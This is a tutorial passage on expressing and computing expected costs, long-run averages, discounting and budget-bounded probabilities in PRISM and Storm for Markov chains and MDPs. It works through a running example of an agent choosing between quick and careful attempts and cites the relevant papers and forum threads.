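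Suppose an attempt lasts one hour on average and costs 1 per hour, success and failure are equally likely, and a repair lasts half an hour on average and costs 6 per hour. The total rate is 1 out of "work" and 2 out of "repair", so q = 2 is enough. At a tick in "work", the agent stays with probability 0.5 and moves to "done" or "repair" with probability 0.25 each. At a tick in "repair", it returns to "work". The expected cost rates after 0, 1, 2 and 3 ticks are 1, 2, 1.25 and 1.125. The probabilities of exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 ticks in one hour are 0.135, 0.271, 0.271 and 0.180. Multiplying each rate by its probability and adding the four products gives 1.22, while the full sum, which is the value of `I=1`, is 1.33. Later terms shrink quickly, so a program can cut the sum off once the rest is negligible. The expected cost over the first hour, `C<=1`, is 1.34.

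The two numbers are close but have different units. The value of `I=1` is the rate of spending after one hour, and the value of `C<=1` is the money spent during that hour. PRISM also allows `I` on a CTMC whose state rewards are not rates, such as the length of a queue.

Computing `F "done"` does not require uniformisation, because only the average cost of a stay in each state matters. A stay in "work" costs 1 on average and a stay in "repair" costs 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the equations and the answer, 5, are the same as in discrete time.

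### When the answer is infinity

The definition of F assigns infinity to every path that never reaches the goal, so the expected value is infinite if such paths have any positive probability. Suppose that one repair in a hundred breaks the agent permanently, so that "repair" leads back to "work" with probability 0.99 and otherwise to a new state "broken" that has cost 0. The agent finishes with probability 0.5/0.505, about 0.99, but `R=? [ F "done" ]` returns infinity, and any property that puts a finite upper bound on it is false.

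PRISM applies this rule even where no cost ever arises. In *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM* (Susu, 2010), a thread on the tool's forum, a user asked about getting infinity for an unreachable goal with all rewards set to 0, and Parker confirmed that this result follows from the definition. An infinite result therefore does not necessarily mean that the system accumulates a large cost. To check whether the rule explains the infinity, a user can also query `P=? [ F "done" ]`, since a probability below 1 is enough to cause it.

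The total reward `C` avoids the problem because it has no goal. In the model with the "broken" state, its equation is x = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.99x), which gives 2.5/0.505, about 4.95. This is less than the 5 of the agent that never breaks, because a broken agent accumulates no further cost. A reader who sees only the total could mistake the less reliable agent for the better one.

The goal can also include the failures, as in `F ("done" | "broken")`. The value is then finite, here again 4.95, but in an MDP the minimum can favour an early failure over a costly success. Forejt and colleagues compute one such case, a variant of their task with a safe and a risky procedure. Each attempt costs 4 before the procedure itself. The safe procedure adds 1 and still succeeds with probability 0.3, but now it also fails permanently with probability 0.1. The risky one adds 4 and succeeds with probability 0.5,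 and its failures are permanent as well. No policy succeeds for certain, so the minimum expected cost until success is infinite. The minimum until success or failure is 8, which the policy attains by choosing the risky procedure immediately. Always choosing the safe procedure costs 12.5 but succeeds with probability 0.75. Minimising the cost until success or failure therefore needs a second requirement on the probability of success.

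The total reward `C` is infinite whenever a cost recurs forever with positive probability. In Sarwar, the user had modelled an autonomous vehicle as an MDP and asked for the maximum total number of lane changes, and PRISM returned infinity. Parker explained that some policy changed lanes infinitely often inside a loop, and suggested `Rmax=? [ F "end" ]` instead, provided that the model had a natural end point. This helps if the loop lies after the end point, but if it lies before, a policy can stay in the loop forever without reaching the end, and the maximum is still infinite.

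On an MDP, `Rmin` with `F` is finite if at least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1, while `Rmax` is infinite if any policy reaches it with probability less than 1. If we add an action "wait" to the running example, with repairs again at 3, that leaves the agent in "work" for a step at no cost, `Rmax=? [ F "done" ]` rises from 5.75 to infinity. This is because one policy waits forever, even though it accumulates no cost.

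Cycles of zero cost also upset the minimum, in a less visible way. With "wait", the equation for Rmin becomes

```
x = min( 1 + 0.5*(3 + x),  4 + 0.2*(3 + x),  x )
```

and every number from 0 to 5 solves it. An algorithm that starts from 0 and applies the equation repeatedly gets 0 each time and stops with the wrong answer. The correct one is 5, since waiting forever never reaches the goal and therefore counts as infinitely expensive. The remedy that Forejt and colleagues describe is to transform the MDP before solving it, by removing the end components that contain only zero costs. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever. Here it is "work" together with "wait". According to its change log, PRISM has checked MDPs for zero-reward loops since version 4.0 in 2011.

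The same action makes 0 the correct minimum for the total reward. `Rmin=? [ C ]` is the lowest total cost when the agent does not have to finish the task, so an agent that never starts achieves it. An idle agent can always meet an upper limit on total cost, so a specification also needs to require that the agent complete the task.

PRISM added support for `C` in stages. Its change log records support for DTMCs in 2015. Later versions added CTMCs and the maximum on MDPs, but in 2022 Parker still called the code for `C` incomplete in a reply to Susu's thread. PRISM 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, fully supports `C`, according to its release notes.

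### Why benefits cannot offset costs

All forms except I require non-negative values. A sum of non-negative terms either converges to a finite value or grows without limit, so the total over an infinite path is always defined. With mixed signs, the total may be undefined. For example, if a path alternately adds 1 and subtracts 1, its running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. I involves no sum, so a state may have a negative value, such as a temperature below zero.

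Numbers that are all negative pose no real difficulty. The user enters them as positive costs and exchanges minimum and maximum, which is the advice Parker gave in Sarwar to someone who wanted acceleration to count as a negative reward. Genuine mixtures are harder. In Mark (2017), in *Negative reward*, another forum thread, a user wanted to model heating and cooling as gains and losses of the same quantity. For a DTMC, Parker proposed splitting the structure in two and subtracting the results:

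```
R{"pos"}=? [ F "target" ] - R{"neg"}=? [ F "target" ]
```

This works if both values are finite, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values. On an MDP it can give the wrong answer, since different policies may be optimal for the two queries. Suppose that each careful attempt in the running example yields a by-product worth 2. The lowest expected cost is 5, under "quick", and the highest expected benefit is 2.5, under "careful". Subtracting gives 2.5, but the lowest net cost that any policy achieves is 3.25, under "careful".

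In this example the modeller can enter 2 instead of 4 as the cost of a careful attempt, because every step still has a positive net cost. This does not work when a step earns more than it costs. For that case Parker suggested adding a counter variable with fixed upper and lower limits to the model, though this creates many more states. Within days, Joachim Klein, another contributor to the thread, built a development version of PRISM that accepted both positive and negative values for DTMCs. Parker wrote in 2022 that, for MDPs, such mixtures were harder to handle without a time limit.

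The restriction is useful for setting cost limits. The accumulated cost in an R formula never decreases along a path, so an agent cannot offset early overspending with later earnings. If a modeller enters net figures, earnings can offset spending, and the formula no longer shows how much the agent spent.

### Discounting later costs

In 2010, when Susu asked for discounted rewards, Parker answered that PRISM did not implement them but that a user could adapt the code without much trouble. Someone did exactly that in 2022. Version 4.11 finally built them in, for DTMCs and MDPs. Discounting multiplies a cost at step i by d^i, where the discount factor d is below 1, so later costs count for less. The manual of PRISM gives the formula for the cumulative form, which in the notation used here is:

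```
R=? [ C{discount=d}<=k ]   =   expected value of  ( d^0 * c(0) + d^1 * c(1) + ... + d^(k-1) * c(k-1) )
```

With d = 1 this is the ordinary `C<=k`. The total reward and the reachability reward take a discount factor in the same way, as in `R=? [ F{discount=0.9} "done" ]`. For the policy "quick" in the running example, the equations become x(work) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × x(repair) and x(repair) = 3 + 0.9 × x(work). Substituting the second into the first gives x(work) = 2.35 + 0.405 × x(work), so the discounted cost until "done" is 2.35/0.595, about 3.95, compared with 5 without discounting.

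The discount factor of 0.9 can also be read as the probability that the agent keeps running after each step, which makes 3.95 the agent's ordinary expected cost. The total reward cannot diverge because the agent runs for only 10 steps on average. For example, a cost of 1 at every step of an infinite run has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A drawback of discounting is that it can change which policy looks best. When a repair costs 5, "careful" has a lower expected cost than "quick" without discounting (6.25 against 7). With a discount factor of 0.9, "quick" has the lower expected cost (5.46 against 5.85), because the cost of a careful attempt is incurred immediately and the cost of a repair one step later. The effect is much larger over longer delays. A certain loss of 500 at step 50 adds only about 2.6 to the discounted total, so a system that is sure to incur it can still meet a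 limit of 5.

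## Long-run average cost

Some systems never finish, such as a server or an agent that takes on a new task after each old one. If any cost keeps recurring, their total cost is infinite, and discounting makes it finite only by shrinking whatever happens late. The long-run average divides the cost by the number of steps instead:

```
R=? [ S ]   =   limit, as t grows, of
                (1/t) * expected value of ( c(0) + c(1) + ... + c(t-1) )
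```

In a CTMC, t is the elapsed time, so the long-run average is a cost per time unit. If the reward is power consumption, `R<=0.7 [ S ]` requires the long-run average power to be at most 0.7. Throughput, average response time and mean time between failures are also long-run averages. De Alfaro argued in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems* (1998) that the formal specification methods of the time could not express such properties.

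The running example gets a long run if the agent starts a new task after each "done". In the PRISM text of the chain that always chooses "quick", one command changes:

```
[] s=2 -> (s'=0);
```

The agent is now in "work" at every even step. At every odd step it is in "repair" or "done", with probability 0.5 each. The expected cost at an instant therefore alternates between 1 and 1.5, so it has no limit. But the average, `C<=t` divided by t, is 1, 1.25, 1.17 and 1.25 for t = 1 to 4, and it tends to 1.25.

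### Where a chain ends up

Only states that the chain keeps returning to affect the average. A bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and within which it can get from any state to any other. Meggendorfer (2023), in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, describes the classical calculation. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a BSCC and then visits each of its states infinitely often. So a program finds the BSCCs, computes the share of steps the chain spends in each state of a BSCC, and weights the results for each BSCC by the probability of ending up in it.

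These shares are the stationary distribution. The share of a state equals the sum of the shares of its predecessors, each multiplied by the probability of moving from there to the state. The restarting chain is a single BSCC, and its equations are:

```
share(work)   = share(repair) + share(done)
share(repair) = 0.5 * share(work)
share(done)   = 0.5 * share(work)
share(work) + share(repair) + share(done) = 1
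```

The solution is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the average cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.25 per step. Always choosing "careful" gives shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3.

Weighting matters when there are several BSCCs. Suppose the model begins with an installation step, and one installation in ten produces a faulty agent whose attempts succeed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The faulty agent spends half its steps in "work", 0.45 in "repair" and 0.05 in "done", at an average cost of 1.85. The long-run average from the initial state is 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 1.85 = 1.31, so `R<=1.4 [ S ]` is true there. However, no single agent averages 1.31, because a normal agent averages 1.25 and a faulty one 1.85. The query `P=? [ F (R>1.4 [ S ]) ]` gives the probability of reaching a state whose own long-run average is above 1.4, which is 0.1.

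### Choosing where to stay

In an MDP, the average cost under a policy may never converge. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) describes a run that alternates between two states and stays twice as long each time. If one state costs 0 per step and the other 1, the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Definitions for MDPs therefore use the lower or upper limit of the average, which always exists. In a finite MDP, however, some memoryless deterministic policy attains the optimum, and its average has an ordinary limit, as Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) recall in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*.

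In MDPs, end components play the role that BSCCs play in Markov chains. They are sets of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever. A maximal end component (MEC) is not contained in any larger one. Within a MEC, a policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1, and the cost of getting there does not affect the long-run average. The optimal average is therefore the same for all states in the MEC, and a model checker can compute it for each MEC separately.

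One method uses the recursion for `C` from the previous section, with a minimum over the actions in each state. According to Meggendorfer, what one more step adds to the total approximates the average, and the true value lies between the smallest and the largest addition over all states. In the restarting example, these are 1 and 1.5 from the second step onwards. The gap never closes, because the agent is in "work" at every other step. Ashok and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to add a loop to each state. If the agent repeats its current state with probability 0.5 and pays for it again, the shares stay the same but the alternation disappears:

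| Steps | Added from "work" | Added from "repair" | Added from "done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 1.25 | 1.625 | 0.875 |
| 4th | 1.25 | 1.4375 | 1.0625 |

The gap halves with each step, and the program can stop once it is small enough. This test does not work on a whole MDP, because different MECs can have different averages. With a sound and a faulty agent in the same model, the gap never falls below 0.6, the difference between 1.25 and 1.85.

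To combine the MECs, Ashok and colleagues collapse each one into a single state and give it an extra action, "stay". This action leads to a special final state with probability equal to the MEC's average cost divided by the highest cost of any step, and otherwise to a second final state. The optimal average is then that highest cost times the optimal probability of reaching the special state, so the problem becomes an ordinary reachability query. Suppose the operator can either install an agent, as above, or lease one that costs 1.5 at every step. The highest cost of a step is 4, for a careful attempt. Installing reaches the special state with probability 0.9 × 0.3125 + 0.1 × 0.4625 = 0.3275, and leasing with probability 0.375. Installing is better, at 4 × 0.3275 = 1.31 per step.

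A policy can also leave a MEC. If the operator can scrap a faulty agent for a fee of 1,000 and install a new one, the minimum long-run average cost falls to 1.25, the average for a sound agent. The operator pays about 111 in fees on average before getting a sound agent, but these fees do not affect the long-run average.

### Per step, per hour or per task

"Careful" costs 1.84 times as much as "quick" per step but only 1.15 times as much per finished task, because it takes fewer steps on average to get from one "done" to the next. Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, use such cycles to compute the stationary probability of a state, dividing its expected number of visits per cycle by the expected length of the cycle. With "quick", a cycle contains on average one visit to "done", two to "work"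 and one to "repair", so it takes 4 steps and costs 5, or 1.25 per step. With "careful", a cycle takes 2.5 steps on average and costs 5.75, or 2.30 per step.

A careful agent spends more per step partly because it finishes more tasks. If a repair costs 5 instead of 3, the two measures favour different policies:

| Policy | Cost of a repair | Cost per step | Tasks per step | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
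| quick | 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| careful | 3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 5.75 |
| quick | 5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 7 |
| careful | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 6.25 |

An agent can also lower its average cost per step by adding zero-cost steps. If a quick agent waits for one step after every task, its cycle grows from 4 steps to 5 and its average falls from 1.25 to 1, although each task still costs 5.

In continuous time, the long-run average cost also depends on how long the chain stays in each state. In the CTMC from the previous section, an attempt lasts an hour and a repair half an hour on average. If a free rest averaging one hour is added after every task, the cost per task is still 5, but a cycle now lasts 2 × 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 hours on average. The average cost is therefore 5/3.5, or about 1.43 per hour.

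Cost per task is a ratio objective, which divides one accumulated quantity by another. For a run with costs c1 and a second quantity c2, which here is 1 whenever the agent finishes a task and 0 otherwise, von Essen and Jobstmann define it as

```
limit, as m grows, of  lower limit, as n grows, of

      c1(m) + ... + c1(n)
    -------------------------
    1 + c2(m) + ... + c2(n)
```

Starting the sums at m and letting m grow removes any finite initial part of the run. The added 1 prevents division by zero and has no effect if the second sum grows without bound. If c2 is 1 at every step, the ratio is the ordinary average. The 2024 paper *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* instead defines the efficiency of a policy as reward per cost.

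Under the definition that adds 1 to the denominator, an agent that keeps incurring cost but never finishes another task has an infinite cost per task, even though its average cost per step can be low. An agent that does nothing has a ratio of 0/1 = 0, so it meets any limit on cost per task or on total cost.

On a chain, PRISM users can obtain the ratio by dividing two queries, given a second reward structure "tasks" with the line `s=2 : 1;`:

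```
R{"cost"}=? [ S ] / R{"tasks"}=? [ S ]
```

For the quick agent this is 1.25/0.25 = 5. If the chain has several BSCCs, dividing the two averages measures a different quantity from the ratio objective. In the installation example, a faulty agent has a cost of 37 per task, and the expected cost per task of a newly installed agent is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 37 = 8.2. Dividing the two averages gives 1.31/0.23, or about 5.70, because faulty agents finish few tasks and so have little weight. The 5.70 is the cost per task across a large fleet, but someone who relies on a single agent may care more about the 8.2.

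On an MDP, dividing the results of two optimisations can give a number that no policy achieves. With repairs at 5, the minimum cost per task is 6.25, but dividing the lowest cost per step (1.75) by the highest number of tasks per step (0.4) gives 4.375. A program can find the true minimum by guessing a cost per task, subtracting that guess from the cost whenever the agent finishes a task, and minimising the average of what remains. With a guess of 6.25, "careful" averages 2.5 − 6.25 × 0.4 = 0 and "quick" averages 1.75 − 6.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. The minimum is 0, so the guess is correct. A negative minimum would mean that the guess was too high, and a positive one that it was too low. Von Essen and Jobstmann instead solve one fractional linear program, without repeated guesses, for MDPs in which every policy leads to a single BSCC.

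### What the tools accept, and what the average leaves out

According to the PRISM manual, `R [ S ]` works only on DTMCs and CTMCs. For an MDP, the user can write out each memoryless policy as a separate chain. That is easy for the two policies here, but ten independent yes-or-no choices would need about a thousand chains. Ashok and colleagues implemented their MDP algorithms as a PRISM package for their experiments. Storm handles MDPs directly, and on the restarting example `R{"cost"}min=? [ LRA ]` gives 1.25 and `R{"cost"}max=? [ LRA ]` gives 2.3. Without the `R`, `LRA>=0.3 [ "up" ]` requires the long-run share of time in "up" states to be at least 0.3.

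Storm's operator also covers Markov automata, which combine the choices of an MDP with the random delays of a CTMC. In a Markov automaton, even the average cost per hour is a ratio, because each step adds both a cost and an amount of time. *Analysis of Timed and Long-Run Objectives for Markov Automata* (Guck, Hatefi et al., 2014) uses this to reduce computing the long-run share of time spent in a set of states to finding maximal end components and solving a ratio objective on an MDP.

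Quatmann and Katoen (2021), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, give an example with three machines. When a machine fails, the factory can repair it or switch to another one at random. Machine 1 runs for 8 days on average, makes 100 units a day and then needs a day of repair at a cost of 1 per day. Staying with it yields 100 × 8/9, or about 88.9 units a day, at a maintenance cost of 1/9, or about 0.11 a day. Machine 3 costs less per day, about 0.09, but yields only 68.2 units. Per thousand units, machine 1 is the cheaper of the two, at 1.25 against 1.33. These figures hold wherever the factory starts, because the days it loses while switching until it gets the machine it wants do not affect the average. (Quatmann and Katoen's main subject, combining averages with totals, belongs with multi-objective queries.)

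A limit on the long-run average cost can miss serious harm, because any finite burst of cost leaves the average unchanged. Suppose again that one repair in a hundred breaks the agent permanently, and that a broken agent costs nothing. The restarting agent then breaks with probability 1, on average after 200 attempts, 100 repairs and an accumulated cost of 500. Its long-run average is 0, so it meets every upper limit. Infinitely many losses can also leave the average at 0 if they become rare enough, as when a policy with memory causes a loss of 500 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A constant cost of 0.01 per step, however, adds 0.01 to the average. The operator therefore suits steady costs such as power consumption or a constant rate of minor errors. For a deployment of known length n, `C<=n` divided by n includes a burst, and a cap on the running total limits it directly.

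## The probability of staying within a budget

The budget probability is the probability that a path reaches a goal state at a total cost of at most b. A path that spends little but never reaches the goal does not count. The query for this probability is called reward-bounded or cost-bounded reachability. Costs are non-negative, so a path's total at its first visit to a goal state is never higher than at later visits, and only the first visit matters.

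In the running example, an agent that always chooses "quick" stays within a budget of 9 if it needs at most two repairs, which has probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. The mean cost is 5, but one run in eight costs more than 9.

The budget probability stays informative even when some runs never reach the goal. If one repair in a hundred breaks the agent permanently, the expected cost until the goal is infinite, but the probability of finishing within a budget of 9 only falls from 0.875 to 0.5 × (1 + 0.495 + 0.495²), about 0.870.

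Counting unfinished runs as failures also prevents a policy from improving its result by never finishing costly runs. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, assume that every policy reaches the target with probability 1. They point out that without this assumption, if only finished runs counted, a policy might avoid the target once its cost had grown. An agent with the free "wait" action from the earlier section could try "quick" once and, after a failure, wait forever. Every finished run would then cost 1, but half of the runs would never finish.

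### Unfolding the model

The most direct method makes the cost spent so far part of the state, so that the budget becomes an ordinary condition on states. In PRISM this takes one constant and one more module:

```
const int B;              // the budget

module purse
  spent : [0..B+1] init 0;

  [quick]   true -> (spent'=min(spent+1,B+1));
  [careful] true -> (spent'=min(spent+4,B+1));
  [fix]     true -> (spent'=min(spent+3,B+1));
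endmodule
```

Modules that share an action name take that action together, so `purse` records every cost while the module `agent` stays as it was. The counter stops at B + 1, which stands for every total above the budget. The query is then:

```
Pmax=? [ F ("done" & spent<=B) ]
```

With B = 8, PRISM returns 0.9, and the unfolded model has 15 reachable states instead of 3. In general, a model with n states can grow to n × (b + 2) states, with one copy of each state for each total from 0 to b and one for overspending. PRISM's manual uses the same technique. For example, the formula `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]` in *Property Specification* requires the probability of more than five errors within 100 time units to be below 0.1, and the modeller has to maintain the variable `num_errors`.

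The counter needs whole numbers, so the modeller has to express fractional costs as multiples of a common unit. Costs of 0.25 and 1.10 need a unit of 0.05, and a budget of 10 then has 200 levels above zero. In a CTMC the total can be any real number, which a counter cannot track exactly, so CSRL needed its own numerical methods.

### One budget level at a time

The unfolded model consists of almost identical copies, and no path ever returns from a higher total to a lower one. A program can therefore solve the copies one after another and discard the old ones. For the running example, let w(b) be the best probability of finishing from "work" with b left to spend. A failed attempt also uses up 3 for the repair, so:

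```
w(b) = 0                                     for b < 1
w(b) = 0.5 + 0.5*w(b-4)                      for b = 1, 2, 3
w(b) = max( 0.5 + 0.5*w(b-4),
            0.8 + 0.2*w(b-7) )               for b >= 4
```

The table lists the probability for each first choice, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

| Budget left | "quick" now | "careful" now | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.5 | 0 (too expensive) | 0.5 |
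| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.96 |

With 7 left, a careful attempt and a repair use up everything, so the agent cannot make a second attempt. With 8 left, it can make one attempt of each kind, and with 11, two careful ones.

*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm for any MDP with whole-number costs. It first replaces each step of cost r > 1 with a chain of r steps of cost 1, so that every step costs 0 or 1. It then computes, for every state, the probability of reaching the goal at no cost, and raises the budget by 1 at a time. For a step of cost 1, it uses the value already computed for the previous budget. A step of cost 0 leaves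 the budget unchanged, so the algorithm runs ordinary value iteration at that budget until the values settle. It never stores more than two numbers per state.

They implemented the method in mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset, and compared it with unfolding on standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Budget | States | States after unfolding | Time to build the unfolding | Time to solve level by level |
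|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff, 7 hosts | 229 | 206,000 | 44.7 million | 273 s | 6 s |
| Randomised consensus, 4 processes | 2,653 | 41,000 | 53.9 million | 365 s | 37 s |
| Shared network cable, up to 2 backoffs | 3,695 | 96,000 | 191.1 million | 1,097 s | 23 s |

The unfolding times exclude the time needed to solve the unfolded model. Hahn and Hartmanns tried a variant that first compresses the model until every transition costs exactly 1. The variant solved a consensus model with six processes in about 19 minutes using 13.4 GB of memory, while the simpler method exceeded the 30-minute limit. On the largest model of a retransmission protocol, the variant ran out of memory at 16 GB, while the simpler method needed 318 MB and 50 seconds.

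Solving for a budget of b also gives the answers for all smaller budgets, so the user gets a whole curve of probability against budget. For an MDP, the curve gives the best result for each budget separately. Hahn and Hartmanns describe it as the cost distribution under a single policy that is optimal for all bounds, but that holds only if the policy takes the remaining budget as an input. In the running example, an agent must begin with "quick" to have any chance of finishing within a budget of 3, and with "careful" to finish within a budget of 4 with probability 0.8, so an agent that starts the same way every time cannot do both.

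### Why the policy must track what is left

For a budget of 8, always choosing "quick" allows two attempts and succeeds with probability 0.75. Always choosing "careful" allows only one attempt and succeeds with probability 0.8. The best policies use one attempt of each kind, in either order, and succeed with probability 0.9. They choose different actions on the first and second visits to "work", which a memoryless policy cannot do.

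Randomness recovers part of the loss. If the agent chooses "quick" with probability q at every visit, its probability of finishing on a budget of 8 is:

```
q * (0.5 + 0.5*(0.8 - 0.3*q)) + (1-q) * (0.8 + 0.2*0.5*q)  =  0.8 + 0.2*q - 0.25*q^2
```

The maximum is 0.84, at q = 0.4. This agent sometimes makes the two choices in a useful order by chance, but at other times it makes an attempt that costs 4 with only one unit left.

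Hahn and Hartmanns cite a theorem that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the cost so far. Such a policy is memoryless in the unfolded model. In the running example, it is optimal for every budget to choose "careful" when at least 4 of the budget is left and "quick" when less is left. Volk and colleagues write that Storm stores such policies as finite-state machines.

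With 1 to 3 left in the budget, the rule picks the low-cost attempt that fails half the time, because no other action can still succeed. Once the budget is gone, the probability of success is 0 whatever the agent does, so every action is equally good. A tool may return any action for these states, including one that runs up large further costs. If the agent carries on after the budget is gone, the modeller needs either a second requirement for its behaviour from that point or an action that stops the run.

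A probability bound on an MDP must hold under every policy. The lowest probability of finishing within a budget of 8 across all policies is 0.75, so `P>=0.9 [ F ("done" & spent<=B) ]` is false for B = 8, even though some policies reach 0.9.

### What the mean leaves open

Minimising the expected cost is a much easier problem, and one might hope that its solution also keeps the budget. Haase and Kiefer give an everyday counterexample: someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. The same happens in the running example, where "quick" has the lowest mean:

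| Policy | Mean cost | Cost at most 4 | Cost at most 8 | Cost at most 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "quick" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| always "careful" | 5.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| "quick" once, then "careful" | 5.375 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "careful" once, then "quick" | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The policy with the lowest mean has the lowest probability in the last two columns and ties for the lowest in the first.

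For a mean of 5, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a cost of 13 or more to 5/13, or about 0.38. The true probability for "quick" is 1/8, since such a run needs at least three repairs. Using the fact that every run costs at least 1 lowers the limit only to 4/12. The ratio between the limit and the true probability grows at higher costs, because the limit for a cost of b or more falls in proportion to 1/b, while the true probability halves with every additional 4 units. For a cost of 41 or more, the true probability is 1/1024, and Markov's inequality gives 5/41, or about 0.12. The mean alone cannot give a better general limit, since the inequality was exact for the erratic agent.

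The budget probabilities do determine the mean. For whole-number costs, the expected cost is the sum of the probabilities of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
E[cost] = P(cost > 0) + P(cost > 1) + P(cost > 2) + ...
        = 1 + 4*(1/2) + 4*(1/4) + 4*(1/8) + ...   =  5      for "quick"
```

For a fixed policy, the full curve of the probability of staying within a budget, plotted against the budget, determines the mean and every other statistic of the total cost.

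### The least budget that suffices

People who plan a system often know the probability they want and need to find the budget that achieves it. A quantile query returns the smallest b for which the budget probability is at least p. In the running example, the answer for p = 0.95 is 11, because the best probability is 0.9 for a budget of 10 and 0.96 for 11.

*Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* traces the question to a project with an operating-systems group, whose members wanted to know how long a process would wait for a lock with a given probability. The least budget with which some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 is 11, and the least with which every policy does so is 20. A budget of 19 is not enough for every policy, because an agent could fail four times with "quick" and then choose "careful", which costs more than the remaining 3. Its probability of success would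 be 1 − 0.5⁴, about 0.94. An engineer needs a budget of 11 if they control the agent's choices and 20 if the agent may choose anything.

The natural algorithm raises the budget level by level until the probability reaches p. It never stops if no budget suffices. In the running example this happens for p = 1, as one more repair is always possible. It also happens for p = 0.995 if the agent always chooses "quick" and one repair in a hundred breaks it, because the agent then finishes with a probability of only about 0.990. The program therefore first computes the probability of reaching the goal without any budget. If that exceeds p, a finite quantile exists. For models in which every policy reaches the goal with probability 1, Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a budget that is certain to be enough:

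```
B = k * ceiling( n * ( -ln(1-p) / m^n + 1 ) )

n = number of states,  k = highest cost of a step,  m = smallest non-zero probability
```

With n = 3, k = 4, m = 0.2 and p = 0.95, B is about 4,500, while the true value for the worst policy is 20. The formula guarantees that the search ends, but it is far too loose to use as an estimate. For models in which some runs never finish, *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* gives a similar bound, which grows as p approaches the probability of ever finishing.

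The problem is easier when success is required with probability 1, or with any probability above 0, because the sizes of the individual probabilities do not matter. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* solves these cases in polynomial time with a method similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. *Energy-Utility Quantiles* (Baier, Daum and colleagues, 2015) extends quantiles to requirements on an expected value, so that energy can be weighed against the utility a system delivers.

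### Why large numbers make the problem hard

An expected cost takes polynomial time to compute, even on an MDP. The probability of staying within a budget has no such guarantee, because the number of levels is exponential in the number of digits in the budget. A budget of 1,000,000 has seven digits but a million levels.

For example, suppose a run tosses a fair coin for each of 40 items and adds the item's cost if the coin lands heads. The mean total cost is half the sum of the costs. The probability of staying within a budget b is the number of subsets of the items whose costs total at most b, divided by 2⁴⁰. If the costs are small whole numbers, many subsets have the same total, and a counter that tracks the running total merges them. If the costs have fifteen digits, almost every subset has its own total, and the counter would need about a trillion values.

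*Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* credits Laroussinie and Sproston with a proof that checking such a bound is NP-hard even on Markov chains, when p and the budget are in binary notation. Haase and Kiefer later located the problem more exactly:

| Model | Without cycles | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | PP-complete | in PSPACE and PosSLP-hard |
| MDP | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

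PP is the class of problems that ask whether at least half of a program's random runs accept, and it includes all of NP. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with polynomial memory, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications outputs a positive integer. EXP-completeness means that no polynomial-time algorithm works for all MDPs, and this holds without an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

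Large budgets are easier to handle on chains than on MDPs. If every step costs 0 or 1, a path that reaches the goal at a cost of exactly 2r has some state at which it has spent r. Summing over this middle state gives the probabilities for 2r from those for r, so about twenty doublings reach a budget of a million. Larger costs enlarge the chain, since each step of cost c becomes c steps, so chains with large and varied costs are still hard. On an MDP, the two halves of a path depend on each other because the best action in the first half depends on how much of the budget is left for the second, so the algorithm in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* goes through the levels one by one.

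For some types of model, no algorithm can answer every budget query. Probabilistic timed automata extend MDPs with real-valued clocks, and their costs can accumulate at a different rate in each state. Hahn and Hartmanns list the budget query for such costs as undecidable, although it is decidable when the budget limits only elapsed time.

### Several budgets in one query

Suppose that each careful attempt also takes up one review by a human, and that only one review is available. A second reward structure counts the reviews:

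```
rewards "reviews"
  [careful] true : 1;
endrewards
```

With only a cost budget of 11, the best probability of finishing is 0.96, and with only a limit of one review it is 1. With both limits it is 0.9, from one careful and one quick attempt. The review limit rules out the two careful attempts that give 0.96, and one careful attempt with two quick ones would cost 12. Three quick attempts cost 9 but succeed with probability 0.875. The answer for two budgets does not follow from the answers for each budget separately, because those answers come from different policies.

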